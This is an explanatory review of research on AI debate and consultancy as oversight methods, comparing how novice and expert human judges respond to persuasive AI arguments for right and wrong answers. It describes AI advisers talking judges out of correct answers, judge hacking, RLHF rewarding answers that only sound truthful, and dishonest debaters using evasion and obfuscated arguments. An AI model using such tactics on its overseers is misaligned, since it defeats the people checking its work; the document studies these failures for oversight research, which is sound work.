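# Novices and experts as judges of persuasive AI arguments

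## What is being compared and how it is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people decide whether an AI system's answers are right, whether developers should train the system to give more answers like them, and whether anyone should act on them. The person deciding is called the overseer, or judge. Judges often know less about the subject than the system does, and a capable system can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. It is not obvious whether specialists handle such arguments better than people with little knowledge of the question and no settled opinion.

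*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that included two statements about a supersonic aircraft crash in 2000. In the true one, the aircraft crashed on a commercial flight and the accident disrupted the market; in the false one, it crashed on a test flight that showed such aircraft to be unworkable. Suppose an AI argues for the false statement clearly, coherently and without hesitation, and explains the engineering. An aviation historian remembers that the flight had paying passengers and rejects the argument. A reader who has never thought about the subject can only judge whether the argument is coherent.

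The historian's advantage is less certain when the wrong answer fits something historians already believe. Someone who starts with the right answer may also abandon it. In one conversation from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI adviser argued for the correct answer on four questions, then talked a participant out of a correct answer on the fifth.

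### Why AI systems depend on human judgement

Much of a modern language model's training relies on people's opinions of its output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare candidate answers to a prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process uses the annotators' preferences as a proxy for truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that those preferences can reflect an answer's length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with the annotator's own views. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if annotators cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF will teach a model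 to sound truthful whether or not it is. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive.

People's judgements matter beyond training. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues trace them from the selection of training data to the auditing of finished systems and the supervision of systems in use. Among the weak points they list are biased judgement and, separately, "expertise-limited verification", where the judge does not know enough to check. The distinction matters here because a specialist might be less ignorant but more biased than a novice.

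The stakes are higher when AI systems do safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on loosely defined, hard-to-supervise research tasks, and that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone catches the error.

### Debate, consultancy and sandwiching

In debate, two AIs or two people argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Both debaters see the question, state an answer, and take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which debater gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on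 the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as something to test in each setting.

The board game Go shows why a novice might be a good enough judge. A beginner cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if a second copy of the program answers it and the two play to the end, the beginner only has to compare the scores. Irving and colleagues give a similar example from arithmetic. One debater states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The debaters then split that half and continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

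So the judge doesn't have to count the primes but must be able to test the last number. A dispute about medicine or history may never come down to anything a layperson can check. The same paper acknowledges the limiting case, in which nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss because the judge never sees the coin.

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with no opponent, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues devised it as a baseline for measuring what debate adds, and gave the adviser a 50% chance of being assigned the correct answer. They meant it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person faces a system that has more knowledge and is set up to mislead them half the time.

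Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is an experiment on a model whose ability at some task falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts supervise the model, and the experts check the result. Cotra's starting point was health advice. A language model may have learned enough about illness to advise people better than an internet forum would, but those people cannot tell whether it is doing its best. The aim is to find a method that lets the non-experts supervise the model as well as the experts would have. For instance, people who cannot program might train a model to write short programs, and professional programmers would grade the results. The professionals have to stay out of the training because the experiment is practice for subjects in which no human expert is good enough.

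### What makes someone a novice

A novice is, broadly, a judge without the knowledge or skill to check an answer alone. The word doesn't distinguish between lacking knowledge of the subject, lacking a prior belief, and lacking skill at judging arguments, though a judge can lack one of these and have the others. A prior belief is the answer a judge thinks is right before hearing the AI, together with the judge's confidence in it.

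Experiments recruit judges with different mixtures of subject knowledge, prior belief and skill in argument. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. They had almost no prior belief about the answers, and in 91% of debates they began by giving each one a probability between 45% and 55%. But 12 of the 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, belonged to a university debate team, so most of them were experienced in argument.

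Carro and colleagues recruited people who had opinions on the topics under debate but no expertise in them. Before reading a debate, 41.3% of those who judged alone picked the true statement, which is below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Both groups are accurately described as "non-expert judges", but that description leaves out most of the differences between them.

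Someone can hold a correct belief about a topic without knowing much about it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges by their general views on COVID-19. They note that someone who rightly believes in masks may still misjudge a specific claim, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

An expert is a judge with training or experience in the subject of the question. The question of whether experts are better judges of AI arguments goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), which asked whether anyone could tell good judges of debate from bad ones. A footnote adds that domain expertise "may be quite different from what makes a good judge". It cites evidence that expertise in a subject seems to reduce bias, but also that expert political forecasters may do worse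 than non-experts.

They suggested picking out good judges by, for example, comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, people with more time to think, or known experts. Experimenters would need to test any such filter on questions whose answers they already know, and the filter might itself bias the choice of judges. They hoped that skill at weighing arguments would carry over between subjects, even though knowledge does not. If so, developers could look for "superjudges" instead of finding a new specialist for every question. Their own informal debates in front of laypeople were largely inconclusive.

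AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds on the 2019 paper and assumes throughout that the model has more knowledge than its human raters. One of its research problems is based on the observation that non-experts can judge a human expert's trustworthiness by tone, confidence or crispness. Nobody knows whether AI systems give similar signals.

### Impartial, or easy to exploit

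The case for a judge without views is roughly the same as for an impartial jury. People who hold a view tend to welcome evidence for it and look for flaws in other evidence. Irving and Askell describe how this could distort training. A judge with strong confirmation bias accepts misleading evidence and ignores the reasons it is wrong, so an AI trained to win learns to supply more of it. A judge with no opinion has no existing view for the AI to appeal to, and is free to follow the better argument.

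The rival hypothesis is that novices are weaker judges because they have no prior knowledge to compare an argument against. They have to go by how it sounds, and a system trained on human approval has had a lot of practice at sounding right. Researchers call it judge hacking when an AI exploits flaws in a judge's reasoning. Carro and colleagues point out that prior beliefs are one such flaw, but a lack of knowledge may give an AI just as much to exploit.

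Both hypotheses predict that judges without firm views will change their minds more often, and such judges do seem to. Jones and colleagues found that the less confident people were in their first answer, the more often an AI adviser changed their minds. This does little to show which hypothesis is right, because a judge who is easily persuaded could be moving from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. The hypotheses differ on whether the extra changes are mostly corrections or mostly errors, so testing them requires counting the two kinds of change separately.

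### Counting changes of mind

Rahman and colleagues supply the terms. A harmful update is a change from a right answer to a wrong one after hearing the AI. A beneficial update is a change from a wrong answer to a right one. Let *a* be the share of questions a judge gets right beforehand, *h* the share of those right answers that the judge then gives up, and *b* the share of the wrong answers that the judge then corrects. For questions with two possible answers:

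final accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*b*

The first term counts the right answers that stay right after the argument, and the second counts the wrong answers that the argument corrects. In an invented example, an expert and a novice each judge 100 questions. The expert has *a* = 0.8, *h* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3. The novice has *a* = 0.5, *h* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6.

| Invented example | Right at the start | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
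|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80 | 16 | 6 | 70 |
| Novice | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

The novice gives up right answers at twice the expert's rate and finishes 10 points behind. But listening to the AI raises the novice's score by 10 points and lowers the expert's by 10. Someone choosing a judge to rule after hearing the AI would therefore pick the expert, though they would probably prefer that the expert not hear the AI at all.

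Both judges are one and a half times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to abandon a given right one, so *b*/*h* is 1.5 for each. The expert still becomes less accurate because the expert has more right answers to lose. Listening raises accuracy only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the judge's starting accuracy. This threshold is 1 for a judge who starts at 50% and 4 for a judge who starts at 80%. An argument can therefore make novices more accurate and experts less accurate, even when *b*/*h* is the same for both.

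Stubbornness can look like good judgement on some of these measures. Discernment means moving towards right arguments and not towards wrong ones. A judge who never changes an answer has *h* = 0 and *b* = 0, and finishes with the same accuracy they started with. This judge resists every false argument but has no discernment, because they resist every true argument too. A judge who always adopts the adviser's answer has no discernment either. In a consultancy where the adviser is right half the time, that judge ends at 50% accuracy however much they knew at the start.

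The same arithmetic applies to real judges. Rahman and colleagues ran 448 consultancy sessions on claims about COVID-19, and the judges were right beforehand in 61.4% of them. The session counts imply that judges dropped a right answer about 31% of the time (*h*) and corrected a wrong one about 46% of the time (*b*). Their accuracy still fell slightly, to 60.0%, because *b* was about 1.5 times *h* and, at that starting accuracy, had to be about 1.6 times *h* to break even.

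The same sessions show that *h* depends on the adviser's arguments as well as on the judge. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, and 10% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one. The overall figure of 31% combines these two rates, and it would rise if the adviser were wrong more often. Harmful update rates therefore cannot be compared directly between a study in which the AI always lies and one in which it lies half the time. The difficulty of the questions also affects the comparison because it changes *a*. A clean comparison of novices with experts would give both groups the same questions and the same mixture of good and bad arguments, but few experiments have done so.

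## Why knowledge could protect a judge or expose one

Few studies compare novices and experts directly, so some expectations have to come from theory. Psychologists and philosophers worked on the problem for decades before AI advisers existed, and their accounts disagree about whether novices or experts are easier to persuade. Most of the psychology research concerns attitudes, such as how strongly someone favours a policy, where no answer is simply right. It provides good evidence about who changes their mind and some evidence about whether they do so in response to good arguments, but it rarely shows whether they end up closer to the truth.

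### Taking an argument in and giving way to it

William McGuire, an American social psychologist, divided persuasion into two steps in work of the late 1960s. A person first has to attend to a message and understand it, which is reception. The person then has to accept it, which is yielding. Much of the persuasion research that followed relied on this division, as Chaiken (1980) notes. A message that fails at either step changes nothing, so:

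chance of a change of mind = chance of reception × chance of yielding

Knowledge makes people more likely to take in a persuasive message but less likely to yield to it. Visser, Holbrook and Krosnick, in *Knowledge and Attitudes*, review studies in which prior knowledge helped people pick out a message's main points, draw inferences from it and remember it. Prior knowledge also gives people more grounds for objecting. Suppose someone with knowledge *k*, on a scale from 0 to 1, takes a message in with probability *k* and then yields to it with probability 1 − *k*. At *k* = 0.1 or *k* = 0.9, the chance of a change of mind is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while at *k* = 0.5 it is 0.25. In this example, people with a moderate amount of knowledge are the most likely to change their minds, because they know enough to follow the argument but not enough to answer it.

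The novice in this example is safe only because they can't follow the argument, and a clear explanation removes that protection. The middle column below assumes that a person who knows nothing has a 50% chance of following the argument, so reception is 0.5 + 0.5*k*. The last column assumes that everyone follows it.

| Knowledge (*k*) | Hard argument | Fairly clear argument | Argument everyone follows |
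|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The peak in the middle disappears and novices become the easiest to persuade. A language model can rephrase an argument until the judge follows it, so on McGuire's account novices are probably at more risk from an AI than the half-informed are. People also seem to argue back less against an AI, which would raise yielding at every level of knowledge. In this example, however, judges yield equally to true and false arguments. Knowledge therefore reduces harmful and beneficial updates alike, and the expert resists persuasion without being better at telling true arguments from false ones.

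The political scientist John Zaller applied McGuire's two steps to public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), with political awareness in place of knowledge. *John Zaller's RAS Model* (receive, accept, sample), a summary of the theory, lists among its axioms that people who are more engaged with an issue receive more messages about it. Another is that people resist messages that clash with their predispositions only if they have the background information to notice the clash. The least aware voters therefore miss a speech from the other side and the most aware dismiss it, while those in between may hear it without recognising where it comes from.

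This kind of resistance comes from recognising whose argument it is, not from finding a mistake in it. A well-informed partisan would also resist a true argument from the other side, and an expert might resist a true claim from a rival school.

*Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) had already proposed a version with two opposing flows of messages, which is closer to an AI debate. In politics, one flow may be much louder than the other, and inattentive people may hear only the louder one. A debate with equal turns removes this imbalance, but a novice may still understand one side better than the other.

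### Weighing the argument or going by its surface

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, distinguish two routes by which a message changes an attitude. On the central route, people think the arguments through and compare them with what they know. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue that takes little thought, such as the speaker's apparent expertise or the number of arguments. A confident tone could also be such a cue. Most cases fall between the two routes.

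Whether people judge an argument on its merits or rely on cues depends on their motivation and ability, and prior knowledge is part of ability. Someone who badly wants the right answer but knows too little may have to rely on cues. If so, paying novice overseers more, or telling them how much is at stake, would not be enough to make them judge an argument on its merits.

Petty and Cacioppo hold that when people change their minds by the central route, the change lasts longer and stands up better to later counter-arguments than a change that rests on cues. An AI that argues an expert out of a right answer may therefore do more lasting damage than one that persuades a novice with a long reply.

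In *Retrieval of Attitude-Relevant Information From Memory*, Wendy Wood (1982) measured people's knowledge of an issue by counting the beliefs and experiences they could recall about it. People who could recall little were more likely to change their opinions. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) also varied the message. They gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list their beliefs about preserving the environment, and two more to list what they had done about it.

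One or two weeks later the students read an interview in which a supposed graduate student in biology argued against preservation. Some read strong arguments, with evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. Others read weak ones, which relied on sources such as a friend's father on the board of a car company. Each argument had a long version of about 160 words and a short version about half that length, with essentially the same information in both.

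The table gives the students' opinions after the message on a 15-point scale, adjusted for their initial opinions. The average beforehand was 2.18, strongly in favour of preservation, so a higher number means the message persuaded them more.

| Student could recall | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| A moderate amount | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
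| Much | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Students who could recall little moved further for long messages than for short ones. They also moved further for weak arguments than for strong ones, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Students who could recall much responded to the strength of the arguments and hardly at all to their length. Averaged across the four messages, the three groups ended at about 4.6, 4.0 and 3.4, a steady decline with no peak in the middle. McGuire's model predicts the same pattern when nearly everyone understands the message, and only six of the 120 students could not recall what position it took.

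The statistical evidence is weaker than the pattern in the table suggests. Each cell holds between 8 and 14 students. Strong arguments persuaded well-informed students more than weak ones did, and long messages persuaded ill-informed students more than short ones did, with both differences significant at the 5% level. But the overall tests of whether knowledge changed the effect of argument strength (p < 0.07) or message length (p < 0.17) were not significant at that level.

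After giving their opinions, the students rated how valid the message was, and knowledge made no significant difference to these ratings. Those who could recall least gave the strong arguments about 10.5 out of 15 and the weak ones about 6.4. These novices could recognise a bad argument when asked to rate it, but their opinions did not reflect this.

However, a strong argument can still have a false conclusion. Both versions supported the same conclusion, and a capable AI defending a wrong answer would presumably offer the strong version, with figures and respectable sources. Knowledge seems to protect judges better against poor arguments than against good arguments for false conclusions.

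In a 1995 chapter, Wood, Rhodes and Biek called this retrievable information "working knowledge" and linked it to resistance. The term suits overseers, because what comes to mind while reading an argument matters more than the subject of the reader's degree. But a count of beliefs includes false ones. In the 1985 experiment, the number of things students had done for the environment also predicted their resistance better than the number of beliefs they held about it, which suggests that some of the resistance came from commitment.

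### When knowledge defends a mistake

If people resist an argument partly because they are committed to their existing views, knowledge may just help them defend those views. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether one wants its conclusion to be true. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, studied a form of it called identity-protective cognition, in which people favour conclusions that fit the values of their group.

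In Kahan's best-known experiment, with Peters, Dawson and Slovic, about 1,100 Americans interpreted a small table of numbers. Some saw results from trials of a skin cream, and others saw crime data from cities with and without a ban on concealed handguns. They had to compare ratios to get the right answer, because the largest number alone suggested the wrong one. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, but on the handgun question they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided.

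That finding has not held up well. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. So it isn't safe to assume that a cleverer judge will be more biased. Numeracy is also a general reasoning skill, and the experiment did not test the effect of knowing a subject well.

A later study, *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* (Kahan and colleagues, 2016), comes closer to testing professional expertise. It gave problems in interpreting statutes to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The judges divided according to their cultural values on climate change and legalising marijuana, much as the public did. On the legal problems, cultural values shaped the public's answers but not those of the judges or lawyers.

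The law students were nearly as biased as the public. They knew more law, so knowledge alone does not seem to have protected them. Kahan and colleagues argue that experts resist bias through professional judgement, which comes from training and experience and directs attention to the features of a case that matter. On this account, experts resist bias only within their own field, and a judge would be as partisan as anyone about climate change. No one in the study argued for a wrong answer, so it supports a claim about bias but does not show whether experts resist persuasion.

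*Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes* (1995) tries to separate knowledge from commitment. People more committed to a position judged evidence more selectively and became more polarised. People whose view was closely linked to their knowledge, values and sense of self were less selective in thinking about the evidence and looked for more information, though they remembered it selectively. That would make an expert whose reputation depends on an answer a worse judge than an equally knowledgeable expert with no such stake.

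A Purdue University dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, was more favourable to novices. It proposed that people with something to gain or lose weigh a message without bias only when they know little about the topic. Two experiments gave this some support.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks what a novice would be justified in doing when two experts contradict each other. A novice, in this sense, has no opinions on the subject or too little confidence in them to use them to choose between the speakers. An expert judging the same disagreement can start from their own opinions and give more credit to a speaker who shares them. This helps when those opinions are right, but if the whole field shares a mistake, it leads the expert to give less credit to the speaker who has the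 correct answer.

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check. The novice is also badly placed to judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion. The novice must therefore rely on evidence about the speakers, and Goldman lists five kinds: how each argues and answers the other, whether other experts agree, their ratings and credentials, their interests or biases, and how often they have been right before.

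AI debate changes the value of these cues, especially when two copies of one model argue for opposite sides. The copies have the same credentials and the same track record, and Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. They are useful because statements can become checkable with time. Only a specialist can say today whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it does. Overseers could compile a track record for an AI model over thousands of questions. It would help them decide how far to trust the model's ordinary answers, but not which copy in a debate is arguing for the correct answer.

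A novice can't use interests to choose between the copies either. Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows the sponsor can make allowances, but in a debate both copies have the same interest in winning. Interests matter more in consultancy, where there is only one adviser, but a novice may have no way of knowing what the adviser's training rewarded.

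Agreement among AIs is an especially tempting cue because copies are so cheap. Goldman's objection is that a guru's followers add nothing to what the guru has said. Let *H* be the disputed claim, *X* the event that the first adviser endorses it, and *Y* the event that a second one does. Their joint endorsement changes the odds on *H* by a factor of:

[P(*X* given *H*) / P(*X* given not-*H*)] × [P(*Y* given *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* given *X* and not-*H*)]

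Suppose the first adviser endorses true claims 80% of the time and false ones 40% of the time. The first ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so a judge who began 50% confident that the claim was true should move to 67% after an endorsement. If the second adviser is a copy that agrees with the first 90% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the second ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the judge should stay at 67%. An endorsement from an independent adviser as reliable as the first should move the judge to 80%.

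Models from different developers may fall between these cases. Goldman makes a similar point about human experts in the same field, who often share influences even when they have not influenced each other. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that agreement without independence is always worthless. He argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

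How each side answers the other is the cue most likely to still help a novice when the debaters are AI models. Goldman suggests that if one speaker rebuts every point and the other leaves points unanswered, a novice can reasonably infer that the first knows more. Two copies of a model know the same things, so a lopsided exchange between them needs another explanation, perhaps that the false side is harder to defend. Irving and colleagues built debate on that assumption. Noticing an unanswered point takes skill at following arguments more than knowledge of the subject, and researchers have used debates about detective stories to test whether experience at judging helps. Speed and smoothness are of little use as cues because any fluent model has both. Goldman already distrusted them because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

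*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic than Goldman. It argues that novices cannot expect to settle the issue themselves, because training gives experts a large advantage, and it proposes giving up the search for a solution. Debate could partly solve the problem if the debaters can narrow a dispute to something the novice can check, as in the prime-counting example. If they cannot, the novice has to judge the speakers instead, with fewer cues than Goldman's layperson had.

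The table translates these accounts into predictions about the rates of harmful updates (*h*) and beneficial updates (*b*).

| Account | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, hard argument | Low *h* and low *b*; the half-informed change most | Low *h* and low *b* |
| McGuire, clear argument | High *h* and high *b* | Low *h* and low *b* |
| Two routes to persuasion | *h* and *b* depend on length and polish | Low *h* against weak arguments, higher *h* against strong ones for a wrong answer; high *b* for strong, correct ones |
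| Motivated reasoning | *h* and *b* depend on the argument, if the novice has no stake | Low *h* and low *b* on questions where the expert is committed |
| Professional judgement | Values bias the verdict | Values bias the verdict only outside the expert's field |
| Goldman, two copies of one AI | Better than guessing only if one side leaves points unanswered or the dispute reaches a checkable fact | Low *h* if the expert's own view is right, low *b* if it is wrong |

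## Debate judges who lack the text or the skill

Researchers have created novice judges in two ways. Some kept capable, motivated judges from seeing a document that the debaters had read. Others asked judges about a subject they had never learned, such as physics or programming. Judges who haven't read a story can still follow everything the debaters write about it, and a genuine quotation can settle a point for them as well as for anyone, but judges who can't program may not know what would settle a point about code.

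Overseers of AI will often lack the skill as well as the facts, but most of the reliable numbers come from experiments that hid a text from the judge. All the experiments on people in this section date from before 2025 and are out of date, because their AI debaters, GPT-4 and its contemporaries, argued much less well than the models of 2026.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues chose questions that are hard to answer in a hurry. In an earlier test of each question, most people who had 45 seconds with the story answered wrongly, and everyone with unlimited time answered correctly. Two debaters read the story and argued for different answers. The judge saw only what they wrote. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer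 in every round, and chose when to end the debate.

Judges earned a score of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is their final probability for the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds they asked for. A judge who says 50% and asks for no extra rounds scores −1. The formula heavily penalizes confidence in a wrong answer. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who is 90% confident scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong.

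The table gives the judges' accuracy, along with that from a similar experiment a year later.

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 88% | 78% |

The people in the first row stood in for AI systems more capable than any in 2023. The 10-point gap between debate and consultancy in that row was only just significant (p = 0.04). Judges could have reached an accuracy of about 92.5% at best, because some questions were ambiguous.

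Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. These judges did not start out with the right answer, so the 40% is not a rate of harmful updates and can't be compared with the 51% in the consultancies on COVID-19 claims run by Rahman and colleagues.

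In human consultancies, where judges questioned a single human adviser, they averaged a score of −1.24. They would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping, although the penalty for extra rounds explains part of the difference. In human debates, they averaged −0.89.

GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges could perhaps tell when it was lying. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. We can learn little from an experiment with such a consultant about how novices would cope with a skilled one.

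### More persuasive debaters

The last row of the table comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Khan, Hughes and colleagues used the same collection of stories, with AI models as the debaters. The 21 paid judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. On a separate set of questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read a finished transcript.

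The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, without telling them to be more truthful. A model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model, which had not read the story, picked the one most likely to win over a judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone consultants did.

Both results reflect which side gained more from the extra persuasiveness. In debates, the debater with the right answer gained more than the opponent. In consultancies, advisers with the wrong answer gained more, possibly because earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones. A novice's risk from a persuasive AI therefore depends a good deal on whether an opponent argues against it.

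Most of this evidence comes from AI models acting as judges. A smaller test with human judges had a similar result for debate: they were less accurate when two weaker models argued. The pattern may not hold far beyond these stories, because later work on a wider range of questions found a smaller benefit from stronger debaters.

### What hidden text can and can't show

In two earlier papers, both from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate on the same kind of question and found that it did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. They gave judges 90 seconds with the passage and then one or two turns of argument between people. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges may have learned more from skimming the passage than from the debaters, and that debaters who expected no further challenge had less reason to be careful. If so, a judge with some knowledge of their own may gain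 less from a debate than one who has none.

Much of the judges' accuracy seems to come from quotations. AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations from the debates. When they instead removed the arguments and left only the quotations, accuracy rose well above that of the normal debate. Most of the human judges who answered a survey also said they relied mainly on quotations. Without quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way of finding out.

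In these experiments, an expert would be someone who had read the story, but no such person judged a debate or faced a dishonest consultant. The nearest substitute comes from the people who originally tested the questions, who got 89% of the hard ones right with the whole story and no time limit. Khan and colleagues treat this as a minimum for experts, because they kept only the questions that all those readers had answered correctly. The figure estimates how often an expert is right before hearing any argument. The experiments did not test how often a debater could talk an expert out of a right answer, so they cannot show whether readers of the story are harder to mislead than non-readers.

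### Differences between equally ignorant judges

None of the judges in these debates had read the story, so differences between them must come from skill, effort or luck. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates, and the top half of judges were each right at least 90% of the time. Picking out the best scores afterwards exaggerates the differences, because some judges will always have been lucky.

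The researchers also fitted a statistical model that separates a judge's skill from chance. It estimates that in a human debate, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 90% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation below average about 79%. For consultancies with GPT-4, the figures are about 97% and 52%. The consultancy estimates are rough because they rest on 76 sessions, but they suggest that some judges were very good at questioning a lone AI adviser while others did little better than guessing.

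Khan and colleagues similarly found that judges differed less in debates than in consultancies, and differed most when the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer. They had cut 30 recruits to 21, keeping those who agreed with other judges and explained their decisions well, so an unselected group would probably vary more. Skill at judging may matter less in a debate because an opponent who points out the other side's mistakes does part of the judge's job.

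Their judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. In debates where judges did not ask questions, keeping only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the debated questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

Michael and colleagues reviewed about two dozen wrong verdicts from human debates and a similar number from human consultancies. They blamed rhetoric or style for only 8% of each group, or roughly two cases, although theories of persuasion predict that people without knowledge will fall for style. In debates, the most common faults were that the honest debater left out important evidence (46% of mistakes) and that the judge missed a clear argument (38%). In consultancies, 52% of the mistakes involved a judge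 who couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

Most of these judges were experienced debaters and may have been unusually hard to impress. They also had no stake in the events of a science-fiction story, whereas people may care a good deal about the answer to a medical or political question.

### Asking about a subject the judge has never learned

A judge who lacks the relevant skill may not understand the question, let alone the answer. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate on whether two classes of computing problems, PP and BPP, are probably equal. Randomised programs can solve the problems in both classes, but the classes differ in how reliable the program has to be. The debaters could point to short excerpts from mathematical definitions on Wikipedia, but not to a page that gave the answer.

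One layperson was present while the debaters wrote the transcript but barely interacted with them, and several others read it afterwards. Even the one who was present believed the liar, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake, which would have been easy to fix. In a second debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

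This was one debate, so it can't provide an error rate, but it shows a failure that more evidence would not have fixed. It also suggests that a judge's questions could help more when the judge lacks skill than they did in the story experiments.

Irving and Askell also guessed that debate might help only judges above some threshold of ability. These judges could follow reasoning they would never have thought of, so debate would make up for their limits. With a weaker judge, debaters would learn to exploit those limits, and debate would make matters worse. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition and noted that the threshold might differ for every question.

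### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debates about physics with laypeople as judges. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates over short, tricky problems that needed little mathematics. One problem was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early debates did not work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

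Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or claimed their earlier words had meant something else. They often won by breaking the problem down misleadingly and then making individually true statements. The team responded by requiring each round to focus on one disputed claim from the round before. It also let debaters question a copy of their opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which would expose any later change of story.

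These rules did not solve a harder problem, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, a report on the next stage of the work. A dishonest debater builds a long argument in which nearly every step is correct. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the mistake is, so the honest debater can only tell the judge that there must be one somewhere.

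Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, an enormous number that mathematicians know is not prime. The liar claims that it has no prime factors, picks some number *X*, and argues first that there is no prime factor below *X* and then that there is none above it. At least one of these steps must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number, which is far harder than showing that it isn't prime.

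Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain how hard factoring is. They were more worried by the physics cases, in which a liar repeatedly chose a plausible smaller claim that was about 50% likely to be true if the main answer was wrong, and argued that it supported that answer. After enough repetitions, the liar had a stock of false but reasonable-sounding claims to build on.

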